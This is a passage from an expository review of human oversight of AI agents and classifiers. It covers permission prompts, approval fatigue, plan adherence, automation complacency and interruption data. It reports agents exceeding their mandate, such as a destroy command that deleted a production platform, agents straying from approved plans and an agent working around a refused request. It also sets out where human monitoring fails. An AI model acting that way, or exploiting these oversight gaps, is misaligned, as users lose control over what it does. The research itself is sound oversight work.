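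The students could not take over the controls either. They watched at least half of a landing, and by then it may have been too late to save a spacecraft in trouble. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) describes this problem in simulated robots that turn camera images and instructions into movements. At each step of a run, a simple statistical predictor estimated the chance of failure from the robot model's internal activity. To test whether a warning left time to act, the researchers returned to saved moments in the run and let the robot continue from each one several times. The predictor generally became more accurate as a run went on, but the chance of recovery fell, so a warning was useful only if it came while the robot could still recover. The lander experiment did not measure when a landing could no longer be saved, so some of the failures that students foresaw may have been impossible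 to prevent.

### Which images a machine gets wrong

In *When will AI misclassify?*, Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023) ran five experiments with natural adversarial examples, which are ordinary photographs that many different image-recognition systems misclassify. A system might label a bird casting a shadow as a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella as a broom. In the first experiment, people with no special knowledge accurately predicted which photographs machines would get right or wrong.

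The next three experiments showed that people could also predict what the wrong label would be, so they must have done more than notice that a picture was unusual. In the first four experiments, participants chose between two alternatives, which is easier than most supervision. In the fifth, photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream, as they might for someone monitoring a camera system, and people could still predict the errors. Nartker and colleagues suggest that people have a sense of how easy or hard a photograph is to classify.

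This work followed *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), which used stranger pictures. Some were patterns that look meaningless to people but that a recognition system confidently labels as familiar objects. Others were pictures of real things, changed slightly so that a system mislabels them. In the first of eight experiments, participants saw one of 48 patterns with two labels, the system's and one taken from another pattern. They picked the system's label 74% of the time, while guessing would give 50%.

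How well people can predict the machine's answer in this way depends heavily on which answers they can choose from. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data. When participants had to choose among all 48 labels, they matched the machine on about 10% of the pictures, whether they were guessing its answer or saying what each picture looked like to them. That is five times the rate expected from random guessing, but none of the 335 people in the two experiments of this kind matched the machine on half the pictures. For slightly altered handwritten digits, people agreed with the machine 16% of the time, compared with 11% expected from random guessing.

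Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own test with ten of the 48 patterns. One contained a bright orange curve, and the machine labelled it a volcano. Participants chose the machine's label about 50% of the time when the three alternatives were random. When the alternatives also suited the picture, such as a lighter, a missile and a table lamp for the orange curve, they chose it 28.5% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Participants were apparently ruling out labels that did not fit the colours and shapes. Ruling out labels may be useful when only a few errors are possible, as with a damaged speed-limit sign, but an unaided supervisor rarely has such a short list.

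Zhou and Firestone had also told participants that the machine sometimes "gives surprising answers" and that they would see the pictures that caused those answers. The participants therefore knew there was a mistake and had to work out what it was, while a supervisor first has to suspect that there is one.

### Expecting the machine to be right

Without that hint, people tend to assume that a recognition system will label an image as they would. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) showed people photographs with two possible labels, one of them correct, and asked which label an AI had chosen. The AI was wrong on 59 of the 89 photographs, including 30 natural adversarial examples. Their published regression implies that a typical participant who received no explanation of the AI's choices would predict about 26% of its errors on the adversarial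 photographs, 27% of its errors on ordinary ones, and 97% of its correct answers.

These participants caught 26% of the errors, a far smaller share than the students caught in the lander experiment. But their false alarm rate was only 3%, which gives a d′ of about 1.3, higher than the students achieved with either pilot. Their warnings were few, though most would have been correct. The comparison is rough, since one of the two labels on each misclassified photograph was the AI's actual mistake, which may have given people a clue. Still, it suggests that the participants missed errors mainly because they set too high a threshold for giving a warning, and that they could have spotted more.

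This would also help to explain why Nartker and colleagues got such a different result with the same kind of photograph. Their participants had to say where machines would go wrong, while Folke's had to say what the AI would answer, which they could do without considering that it might fail. Neither study compared the two questions directly, so other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

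Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, found the same habit in a similar test. Forty-one people who received no explanations expected the AI to choose the correct label in 73% of trials, but it had done so for only 30 of the 89 images (34%). Even if the AI had been wrong every time they expected it to be, they would have predicted only about 41% of its errors. Like Dreyfuss and Raux, Yang and colleagues attribute this to projection, meaning that participants found the images easy and so expected the AI to find them easy too.

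Some participants in this experiment also saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's answer. Seeing the maps led people to predict about 14 percentage points more of the AI's errors, but about 3 points fewer of its correct answers. A map can give people a reason to doubt an answer that looks easy, for instance by showing that the AI relied on the background instead of the object in front of it.

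Feedback alone improved people's predictions only slightly. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label sports pictures as baseball or not baseball. Participants completed three rounds of 20 pictures and saw the classifier's answer after each prediction. The classifier labeled 14 of the 20 pictures correctly in every round. People who saw only the picture correctly predicted an average of 12.0 of its answers in the first round, 13.4 in the second and 12.8 in the third. As in the lander experiment, they would have done better by always assuming the machine was right.

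Other participants also saw, in the last two rounds, the four pictures closest to the one in question by the classifier's internal measurements. They scored 14.3 in the final round, just above the score for always trusting the classifier. But the extra pictures also made them worse at judging for themselves whether a picture showed baseball. Their accuracy fell from about 99% to 93%, while the other group's stayed at 98%. A supervisor who learns to classify pictures as the system does may become worse at noticing its errors.

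### What a game-playing agent will do next

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether people could predict an agent's series of choices, rather than a classifier's single answer to each picture. In their simple strategy game, the agent had to attack one of four objects, such as a tank or a fort, at each of 14 points. The 124 participants were students who had never taken an AI course, though most had experience with strategy games. They had at least eight minutes for each decision, and after each prediction they saw what the agent did.

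Accuracy varied greatly between decisions. At four of the 14 points, at least 75% of participants who received no explanations predicted the attack correctly. At others, no group did better than guessing. At some of these, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. At another, a tank threatened a friendly unit but the agent attacked a different enemy, and 77% of participants got it wrong. Many of them had expected it to attack the tank because the tank was nearly destroyed or because it endangered the friendly unit, as a person might.

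Nobody could see part of the cause by watching the game. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked friendly units at random and lost points for it. After training, it still predicted such losses, even for many attacks on enemies. Only eight participants noticed, and all of them had seen charts of the points the agent expected to gain and lose from each option.

Participants who saw both these charts and saliency maps gave better descriptions of how the agent worked than those who saw neither. But at three of the 14 points, they were the worst of the four groups at predicting its move, and the people without explanations were the best. Some of those who saw both tried to consider everything they had seen, while the people without explanations relied on a simple rule, such as that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, which happened to be right. A supervisor can therefore understand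 an agent better in general and still predict its next step less accurately.

Participants showed no sign of improving over the 14 decisions, even though they saw the right answer each time. But 14 decisions is a small number, and the situations differed widely. Participants also predicted moves rather than failures. An agent can win with a move nobody expected, and a supervisor who foresees every move may still not know whether the plan will work. Surprising moves still matter for supervision, because a person who cannot tell an odd but sound move from a mistake will either interrupt good runs or learn to ignore warning signs.

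### What makes a failure predictable

People predict errors best when they can see the cause and it would make a person hesitate too. A straw umbrella, for example, looks something like a broom. If Kandul and colleagues are right, the human pilot's landings were easier to judge for a related reason, because the students had just spent 30 rounds attempting the same task in the same way. People predict poorly when the system uses a method unlike their own, or when the deciding factor is hidden inside it, like the strategy agent's excessive loss aversion.

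How well people predict an AI agent's choices seems to depend less on the complexity of the task than on whether those choices agree with their intuition. Kandul and colleagues cite Anderson's experiment as evidence that people predict AI less well in complex environments. But the rules and the number of options stayed the same throughout that game, and people still went from mostly right to mostly wrong between one decision and the next, depending on whether the agent's choice matched their intuition.

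People who look for mistakes can also find some they would otherwise overlook, at least in photographs. Experience helps when the failures follow a simple rule, as they did for some of the workers who learned when to distrust the simulated AI Marvin. It helped little with the baseball classifier, whose errors had no obvious pattern.

The successes with photographs have limited bearing on runs in progress, because the person sees only the input and does not watch the classifier work. Recognising that a photograph is hard is useful when deciding what to delegate, but it does not show that someone could notice a run going wrong. In the lander experiment, the task was always to land between the flags, so students had to rely much more on what the pilot had done.

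Automatic predictors of agent failure raise the same difficulty. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes several that use the record of an agent's steps. They can be scored by the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. A predictor by Cho and colleagues, using complete runs, scored 0.94 on customer-service tasks for a telecoms company and 0.80 on software tasks. The students' d′ of 0.40 for AI landings corresponds to about 0.61 on this scale, though they saw only part of each run and the tasks were very different.

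A predictor may get a high score partly by recognising hard tasks. If an agent usually fails at one task and succeeds at another, the predictor can score well by telling the two tasks apart, without detecting anything that went wrong during the run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* therefore compares successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. It would be useful to test human supervisors in a similar way, because if they couldn't tell such runs apart, they would have little basis for choosing which one to stop.

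Grigorev stopped his first run because its output contradicted what he expected. The later destroy command didn't contradict his expectations, so he saw no reason to stop it.

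## Approving plans and actions before they happen

Before an agent acts, a supervisor can approve its whole plan, approve each action separately, or grant standing permission for certain kinds of action. The supervisor has to predict how the whole run will go when approving a plan, what one command will do when approving an action, and that no later command of that kind will cause harm when granting standing permission.

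### What each kind of approval offers

A permission prompt asks the person to approve a single action once the agent has chosen an exact command. But prompts often reveal little about what the command will do. In most agents on the market, they show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The command that deleted Grigorev's course platform, "terraform destroy", doesn't show what it will delete.

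A plan puts the actions in context, and the person can read it in one go. Changing it also takes little work, because the agent hasn't built anything yet. This was one reason the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, put effort into planning. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers and analysed 102 discussions on Reddit. These developers often wrote a plan that served as the instructions, whereas Sheridan treated planning and instructing as separate steps. Some used the plan to set limits, such as which files the agent could change. But people approve a plan before the agent has found out what the task involves, and the plan may not list the commands the agent will run.

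Standing permission avoids the interruption. It suits commands that a person would approve every time, such as listing the files in a folder, but a rule can easily cover more than the user intended. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any script in a language such as Python, which is almost as broad, because a script can delete files or run other commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

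### The dangerous-command experiment

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous command in a permission prompt. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

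The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode, a feature in which an AI model checks actions and blocks those that look risky. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The table shows how the two sets of decisions overlapped, with some figures calculated from those Anthropic published.

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
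|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's performance stayed the same throughout. The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to permission prompts as they answer more of them. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because testers missed about 83% even early on. It may not explain the whole decline either. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the command appeared. If it did not, the late group may have included more people who clicked through prompts quickly from the start.

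The testers may have been less careful than developers at work, because they weren't working on their own projects, had no data of their own to lose, and could reasonably assume that a test environment was safe. But they also knew that someone was judging them, and the command was meant to be obviously dangerous, which should have made it easier to catch. The experiment can't show which effect was stronger.

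Anthropic was also justifying a change to its own product, since the article announced that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team subscribers a week later. The experiment gives only hit rates, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes tests in which an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

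### What approval rates show

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Many users may click through prompts by reflex, as Anthropic infers from the high approval rate, but the rate alone is weak evidence for this because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. The rate also leaves out commands that users have already allowed through standing rules.

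People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as complexity or a missing detail. The developers Park and colleagues observed often went through several versions before letting the agent start. A request to run a set of tests gives a developer much less to disagree with. The 39% shows that users don't approve everything an agent proposes. But Anthropic did not put dangerous steps into plans to see how many people noticed, so the figure is not evidence that people are better at catching danger in a plan than in a prompt.

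The catch rate from the experiment says more about the risk. Suppose a developer answers 200 prompts a day on 250 working days a year, and one command in 1,000 is dangerous:

200 × 250 = 50,000 prompts a year

50,000 × 0.001 = 50 dangerous commands

50 × 0.136 ≈ 7 caught, leaving 43 approved

This developer would meet a dangerous command about once a week and would approve the first one after about six working days, on average. At the 5% catch rate from late in the sessions, they would catch only two or three a year. These results depend heavily on the assumed share of commands that are dangerous. If it were one in 100,000, the developer would meet one every two years.

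Reading each prompt carefully for 15 seconds would take the developer 50 minutes a day, or more than four hours for each dangerous command. Rejecting more commands without reading them more carefully would block many harmless ones. If people reject about 3% of harmless commands, in line with the usage data, a hit rate of 13.6% gives a d′ of about 0.8. To catch half the dangerous commands with the same d′, the developer would have to reject about 22% of the harmless ones, or more than 40 a day. This is a rough estimate because it combines the testers' hit rate with ordinary users' rejection rate.

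### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions.

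These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the monitoring flags. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 12 of which involved serious harm. If the monitoring flagged all of these, along with 178 other manual sessions and 488 other auto-mode sessions, the shares would be 12 in 190 (6.3%) for manual mode and 12 in 500 (2.4%) for auto mode, even though the two modes were equally safe.

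The users may also have differed, since auto mode was not yet the default and people working on live systems may have been more likely to keep approving actions by hand. Their mistakes would have done more damage in either mode. In some manual sessions, a standing rule may have let commands through without review. The experiment is better evidence that the automatic check catches more, because the testers and the check judged the same commands.

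### Why people approve without reading closely

Many developers admit they don't read every permission request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about these requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Others blamed deadlines or relied on the isolated environment in which the agent ran.

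People also try to save their attention for risky requests, which is sensible when most prompts in a long series are harmless. In the same survey, 77% said they were more careful with requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. But the testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, which suggests that people may overestimate how well they spot risky requests. The comparison is indirect because the survey covered different people and relied on self-reports.

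Knowing about the risks does not seem to be enough to make developers review agents' actions closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This counts against the idea that developers approve too readily because nobody has warned them, though it does not show that knowing about the risks makes them careless.

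Developers who review code carefully do not always review actions carefully. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reading the code afterwards may not reveal what a command did, since an agent can delete a database or read a password without leaving any trace in the program it writes. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to look less closely at the actions they were asked to approve.

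Uninformative prompts also make review less effective. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do, with some reports involving both problems. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current interfaces demand too much of the person approving, who must remember the agent's goal, plan and previous actions to judge a command properly.

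People can do much better when prompts are few and easy to understand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action, each described in plain language, blocked 59.6% of the unrequested actions and only 5.9% of the necessary ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

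The low catch rate in Anthropic's experiment is therefore not a fixed limit on human attention. But Yan's task was easier. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, so participants had good reason to stay alert, and they had only 18 decisions to make. They also needed no technical knowledge to see that a lounge pass was an unwanted expense. The experiment does not show which of these differences mattered most.

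Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules before the day began. For each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something, they chose whether the agent could act freely, had to ask, or must never act. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which left most decisions for later. This group's rate of blocking unrequested actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved everything individually. Participants had manually approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, so the rules alone accounted for few of them.

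Yan's results do not show why these participants approved so much. They may have felt that setting rules had already dealt with the risk. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment. Either way, a past approval is a poor basis for standing permission. As Salerno and colleagues point out, someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or in a hurry, and may not want the agent to do the same thing again without asking.

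### Whether agents follow the approved plan

Approving a plan gives much less protection if the agent then does something else. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues as evidence that developers tend to assume an agent will follow its plan. The interviews, held in July and August 2025, covered 17 developers, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identify five who treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of its work. "I just look at the plan," one of them said, adding that they did not care what the agent did in between.

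These developers used the shortcut mainly after a run, checking the plan to avoid reading all the code. But some relied on the same assumption before a run, including one who wrote detailed specifications and task lists for the agent to "blindly follow". Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, so the interviews show that the habit exists but not how common it is.

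Agents often depart from their plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models write a plan and then carry out the task. A program checked whether the agent completed every planned step in order, allowing for extra actions in between. On three of the four sets of tasks, agents did so in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. They followed longer plans less often. In a simulated household, agents kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

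This test is strict, since an agent that sensibly skipped an unnecessary step would fail it. Two people who checked a sample of the runs often disagreed about whether the agent had followed its plan. The models were also weaker than the best commercial ones. The exact percentages may therefore not apply to the agents most developers use, but they give little support to the assumption that a plan reliably shows what an agent will do.

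A good plan doesn't reliably predict success either. In the household tasks, an AI judge's ratings of the plans barely correlated with whether the agent succeeded (at most 0.18), although most plans received high ratings, which makes a relation harder to detect. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs by a programming agent and found that a poor plan lowered its performance more than having no plan. Reviewing plans is therefore worthwhile, even if it can't guarantee the outcome.

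*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,623 failures that people had described on Reddit. In 11.5% of them, the agent had strayed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. People are more likely to post about failures that annoy them, so this figure does not show how often agents stray.

Even an agent that follows its plan may have to guess what the user left out. One developer told Park and colleagues that a plan could not capture everything the developer wanted, and that the agent's guesses became visible only in the finished work. A user who rejects an action may also leave out what else the agent should avoid. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on in another way. Similarly, an agent that is refused access to a password file may still look for the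 password elsewhere unless the user rules that out too.

Approving a plan therefore works best alongside separate approval for the few actions that could do lasting damage. Grigorev's plan to delete only the duplicates was sound, so reviewing it more carefully would not have saved the database. He might have stopped the deletion if a prompt had listed the database among the things to be deleted.

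## Watching a system work and stepping in

After an agent has permission to act, a supervisor can still prevent harm by watching the run and stopping it. Industrial plants, aircraft and cars have relied on this kind of supervision for decades, so much of the research on it predates AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) concluded that the human monitor of an automated process "has been given an impossible task". A company automates a process because a computer can run it better than a person, then asks a person to check that the computer is running it well. The monitor can't check each decision in real time, because the computer works faster and takes more factors into account, so they can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the company automated the process because human judgement wasn't good enough, the monitor has little basis for judging even that.

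### Why attention fades

Bainbridge, citing earlier vigilance experiments, wrote that after about half an hour even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively monitor a display on which very little happens. She therefore wanted automatic alarms to detect unlikely faults. But someone then has to notice when the alarm system fails, and operators who have seen a system run well for a long time do not check it properly. The classic remedy was to make operators keep a log of readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

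This decline in checking when a system seems to work well is called complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured it in 40 people who used a simple flight simulator in 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the gauges and corrected faults. The routine missed some faults, which participants had to catch themselves. For some people, the routine's reliability stayed the same, and for others it alternated between high and low every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse than the others at catching the faults it missed.

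An earlier report by the same group, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes such an experiment with 24 people. Sixteen faults occurred in every 10 minutes. At high reliability the routine caught 14 of them and left two for the participant, while at low reliability it caught nine and left seven. After the first 40 minutes, people whose routine alternated between the two levels caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. The detection rate stayed low for people whose routine was constant, with no significant difference between high and low reliability. Frequent failures were apparently not enough to keep people alert, though the groups were small. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the alternating group.

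Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this result. They reasoned that people form an opinion of a device early on and keep it as long as the device behaves consistently. They had told participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, which may explain some of the missed faults. But both groups received this instruction, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

Complacency also depended on having other work to do. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people in the 1993 experiments caught the faults the routine missed very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Many people use an agent so that they can do something else in the meantime, which makes complacency more likely. The result is consistent with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, which applies when very little happens, because faults in the simulation were frequent (about one every 40 seconds in the 1992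 version). According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, experts become complacent too, and simple practice does not prevent it.

### Taking over midway

A supervisor who notices a problem also has to know enough about the current state of the process to correct it. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. Their skills may also have deteriorated from lack of use by the time something unusual goes wrong and they need them.

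Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested this "out-of-the-loop" problem by having an expert system, an early kind of AI program, carry out a navigation task for people. When the system failed, people who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions. Their awareness was probably low because they had been taking in information passively instead of using it to make choices. People who kept more control over the task lost less awareness.

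Automation can also hide a developing fault. Bainbridge notes that an automatic controller compensates for small deviations, so the operator may see no trend until the process is beyond control. A coding agent that works around each error could have the same effect. The user sees steady progress, and when they do interrupt, they may have to reconstruct a long series of workarounds to find the one that caused the trouble.

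### Drivers who looked and still crashed

Some supervisors look straight at a problem and do not act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable self-driving system. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel. After 30 minutes, the car in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Of the 76 drivers whose car did nothing to avoid the object, 21 (28%) hit it while looking at it.

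*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed these 76 drives in more detail. The researchers had told drivers to intervene whenever necessary, such as for objects in the lane. At up to 70 km/h, drivers could first see the object about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the car in front then hid it until about three seconds before impact. Drivers who crashed were generally later to show surprise, put their hands on the wheel, steer and brake, and some never touched the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to their response.

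Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and 77% said that they had not realised they needed to do anything, or had realised it too late. All of them reported high trust in the car. They had seen the cue but did not recognise it as a sign of failure, because a working system would also have approached the object before braking. They could recognise the failure only once the car should already have slowed down, which left them little time.

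The drivers reported their trust and expectations after the event, so the crash may have affected their answers. The drivers who did not expect a failure may also have been the ones who watched the road less. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, examined how 54 of the drivers had behaved before the object appeared. Drivers were more likely to crash if they had looked at the road less, had stared at its centre, or had been slow to look up after a reminder. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the drive. Attention reminders can make drivers look up, but they do not correct the expectation that the car will cope. Drivers with that expectation have less reason to watch, so they see fewer signs that it might be wrong.

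*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a similar accident in December 2022, when a car with driving assistance switched on hit an engineering vehicle in a construction zone on a straight, well-lit expressway. The car gave no warning and braked and steered only when it was already close. The study attributes the crash partly to the driver's over-reliance on the system, though a single accident can't show whether the driver was looking at the road.

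### Waiting for the hazard

People also tend to step in later when they supervise than when they do the task themselves. Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, compared the two in a driving simulator. Forty-eight people drove through a town themselves and also supervised a car that steered and controlled its own speed. Each drive included six events, such as a pedestrian walking towards the road, and in three of them the pedestrian or oncoming car stopped before any danger developed. Most people reacted before the potential hazard became a real one when they were driving, but tended to wait until it had when they were supervising.

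The drivers had been told that the system could not detect or react to any hazard, so if they believed this, they cannot have been waiting for the car to respond. Boredom is also an unlikely explanation, since each drive included six events. But the researchers had asked participants to keep the automation on as much as possible. A driver in manual control can ease off the pedal slightly as a precaution, whereas these drivers had to switch the system off, so some may reasonably have waited until they were sure. Someone supervising an agent has a similar reason to wait, because stopping a run that was going well wastes work.

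Waiting may also become riskier during a long session, because people get worse at telling real hazards from harmless events. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenlee and colleagues in which people pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard during a 40-minute drive. Supervisors and manual drivers performed about equally well overall, but supervisors' performance declined more as the drive went on. Their false alarms increased, and their ability to distinguish hazards from other events (d′) fell.

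Supervisors respond to trouble they can see. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) let 40 people watch videos in a simulator while the car drove itself along a motorway. In heavy rain, with slight swerves and money apparently at stake, participants watched the road more and took over more often than in good conditions. On a later drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Participants watched more closely as soon as the swerving began but stopped as soon as it ended, although Ebinger and colleagues had expected the extra attention to fade slowly. The second failure came about five kilometres after the first, or a little over two minutes at motorway speed, so a driver who relaxed at once would have been poorly prepared for it.

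### How users step in when a coding agent is working

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on how people supervise agents in everyday work. It divides Claude Code sessions into turns, which run from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only about one turn in 1,000 lasted more than 45 minutes. Users therefore rarely have to watch a single turn for longer than Bainbridge's half hour. They are probably more likely to stop paying attention because they do other work during a turn or grow used to good results over hundreds of turns.

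Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any permission prompts in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users still leave more than 90% of the agent's work uninterrupted.

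People interrupt for many reasons besides failure. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that a Claude model classified, the most common reasons were:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
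| To change the requirements | 5% |

If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users interrupt only about 3% of turns (32% of 9%) to correct the agent or give it missing information. Some of these interruptions may have prevented a failure, and others may have come after one. Users who stopped an agent because it was hanging were reacting to a problem they could already see.

Anthropic also analysed agents that other companies had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the agent's tool calls (the individual actions it takes through software) on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labelled them as involving a person when they did not. A long task has too many steps for a person to approve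 each one, and people who attempt such tasks may also be more willing to leave an agent alone. In Claude Code, however, users interrupted more often as tasks became more complex, so people can be involved in a smaller share of actions and still intervene more during the run.

### Active monitoring or late reaction

Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when necessary, perhaps with a better sense of when to do so. On a less favourable reading, experienced users have stopped checking actions beforehand and now react when something visibly goes wrong. They would interrupt more because they no longer stop mistakes at the approval prompt.

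A simple calculation shows how much of the increase the change of mode could explain. Suppose users at every level of experience interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% when they approve everything automatically, and sessions of both kinds have equally many turns. The overall rates for new and experienced users would then be

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%.

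The whole increase would then come from switching modes, and experienced users would be no more watchful than new users in the same mode. But the gap between 1% and 21% is very large. If the real gap is smaller, experienced users must also interrupt more within at least one mode. Separate rates for each mode would settle this, but Anthropic did not publish them.

Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The figures compare users with different amounts of experience, and the heaviest users may have differed from the others from the start. The data cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent needed too much correction may have stopped using it long before reaching that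 total.

Interruptions can also fall because the agent has improved and needs fewer corrections. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The number of interruptions is therefore a poor measure of supervision unless we also know the number of failures. The table shows two invented users who each interrupt 9 of 100 turns. Ten of the 100 turns would fail if nobody stepped in.

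| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Failing turns interrupted (of 10) | 7 | 1 |
| Successful turns interrupted (of 90) | 2 | 8 |
| Hit rate | 70% | 10% |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 9% |
| d′ | 2.5 | 0.1 |

User A is good at spotting failures, while User B interrupts almost at random. To tell such users apart, researchers would need to know how the interrupted turns would have ended. They could restore a copy of the project from the moment of interruption and let the agent continue several times, much as researchers did with the simulated robots.

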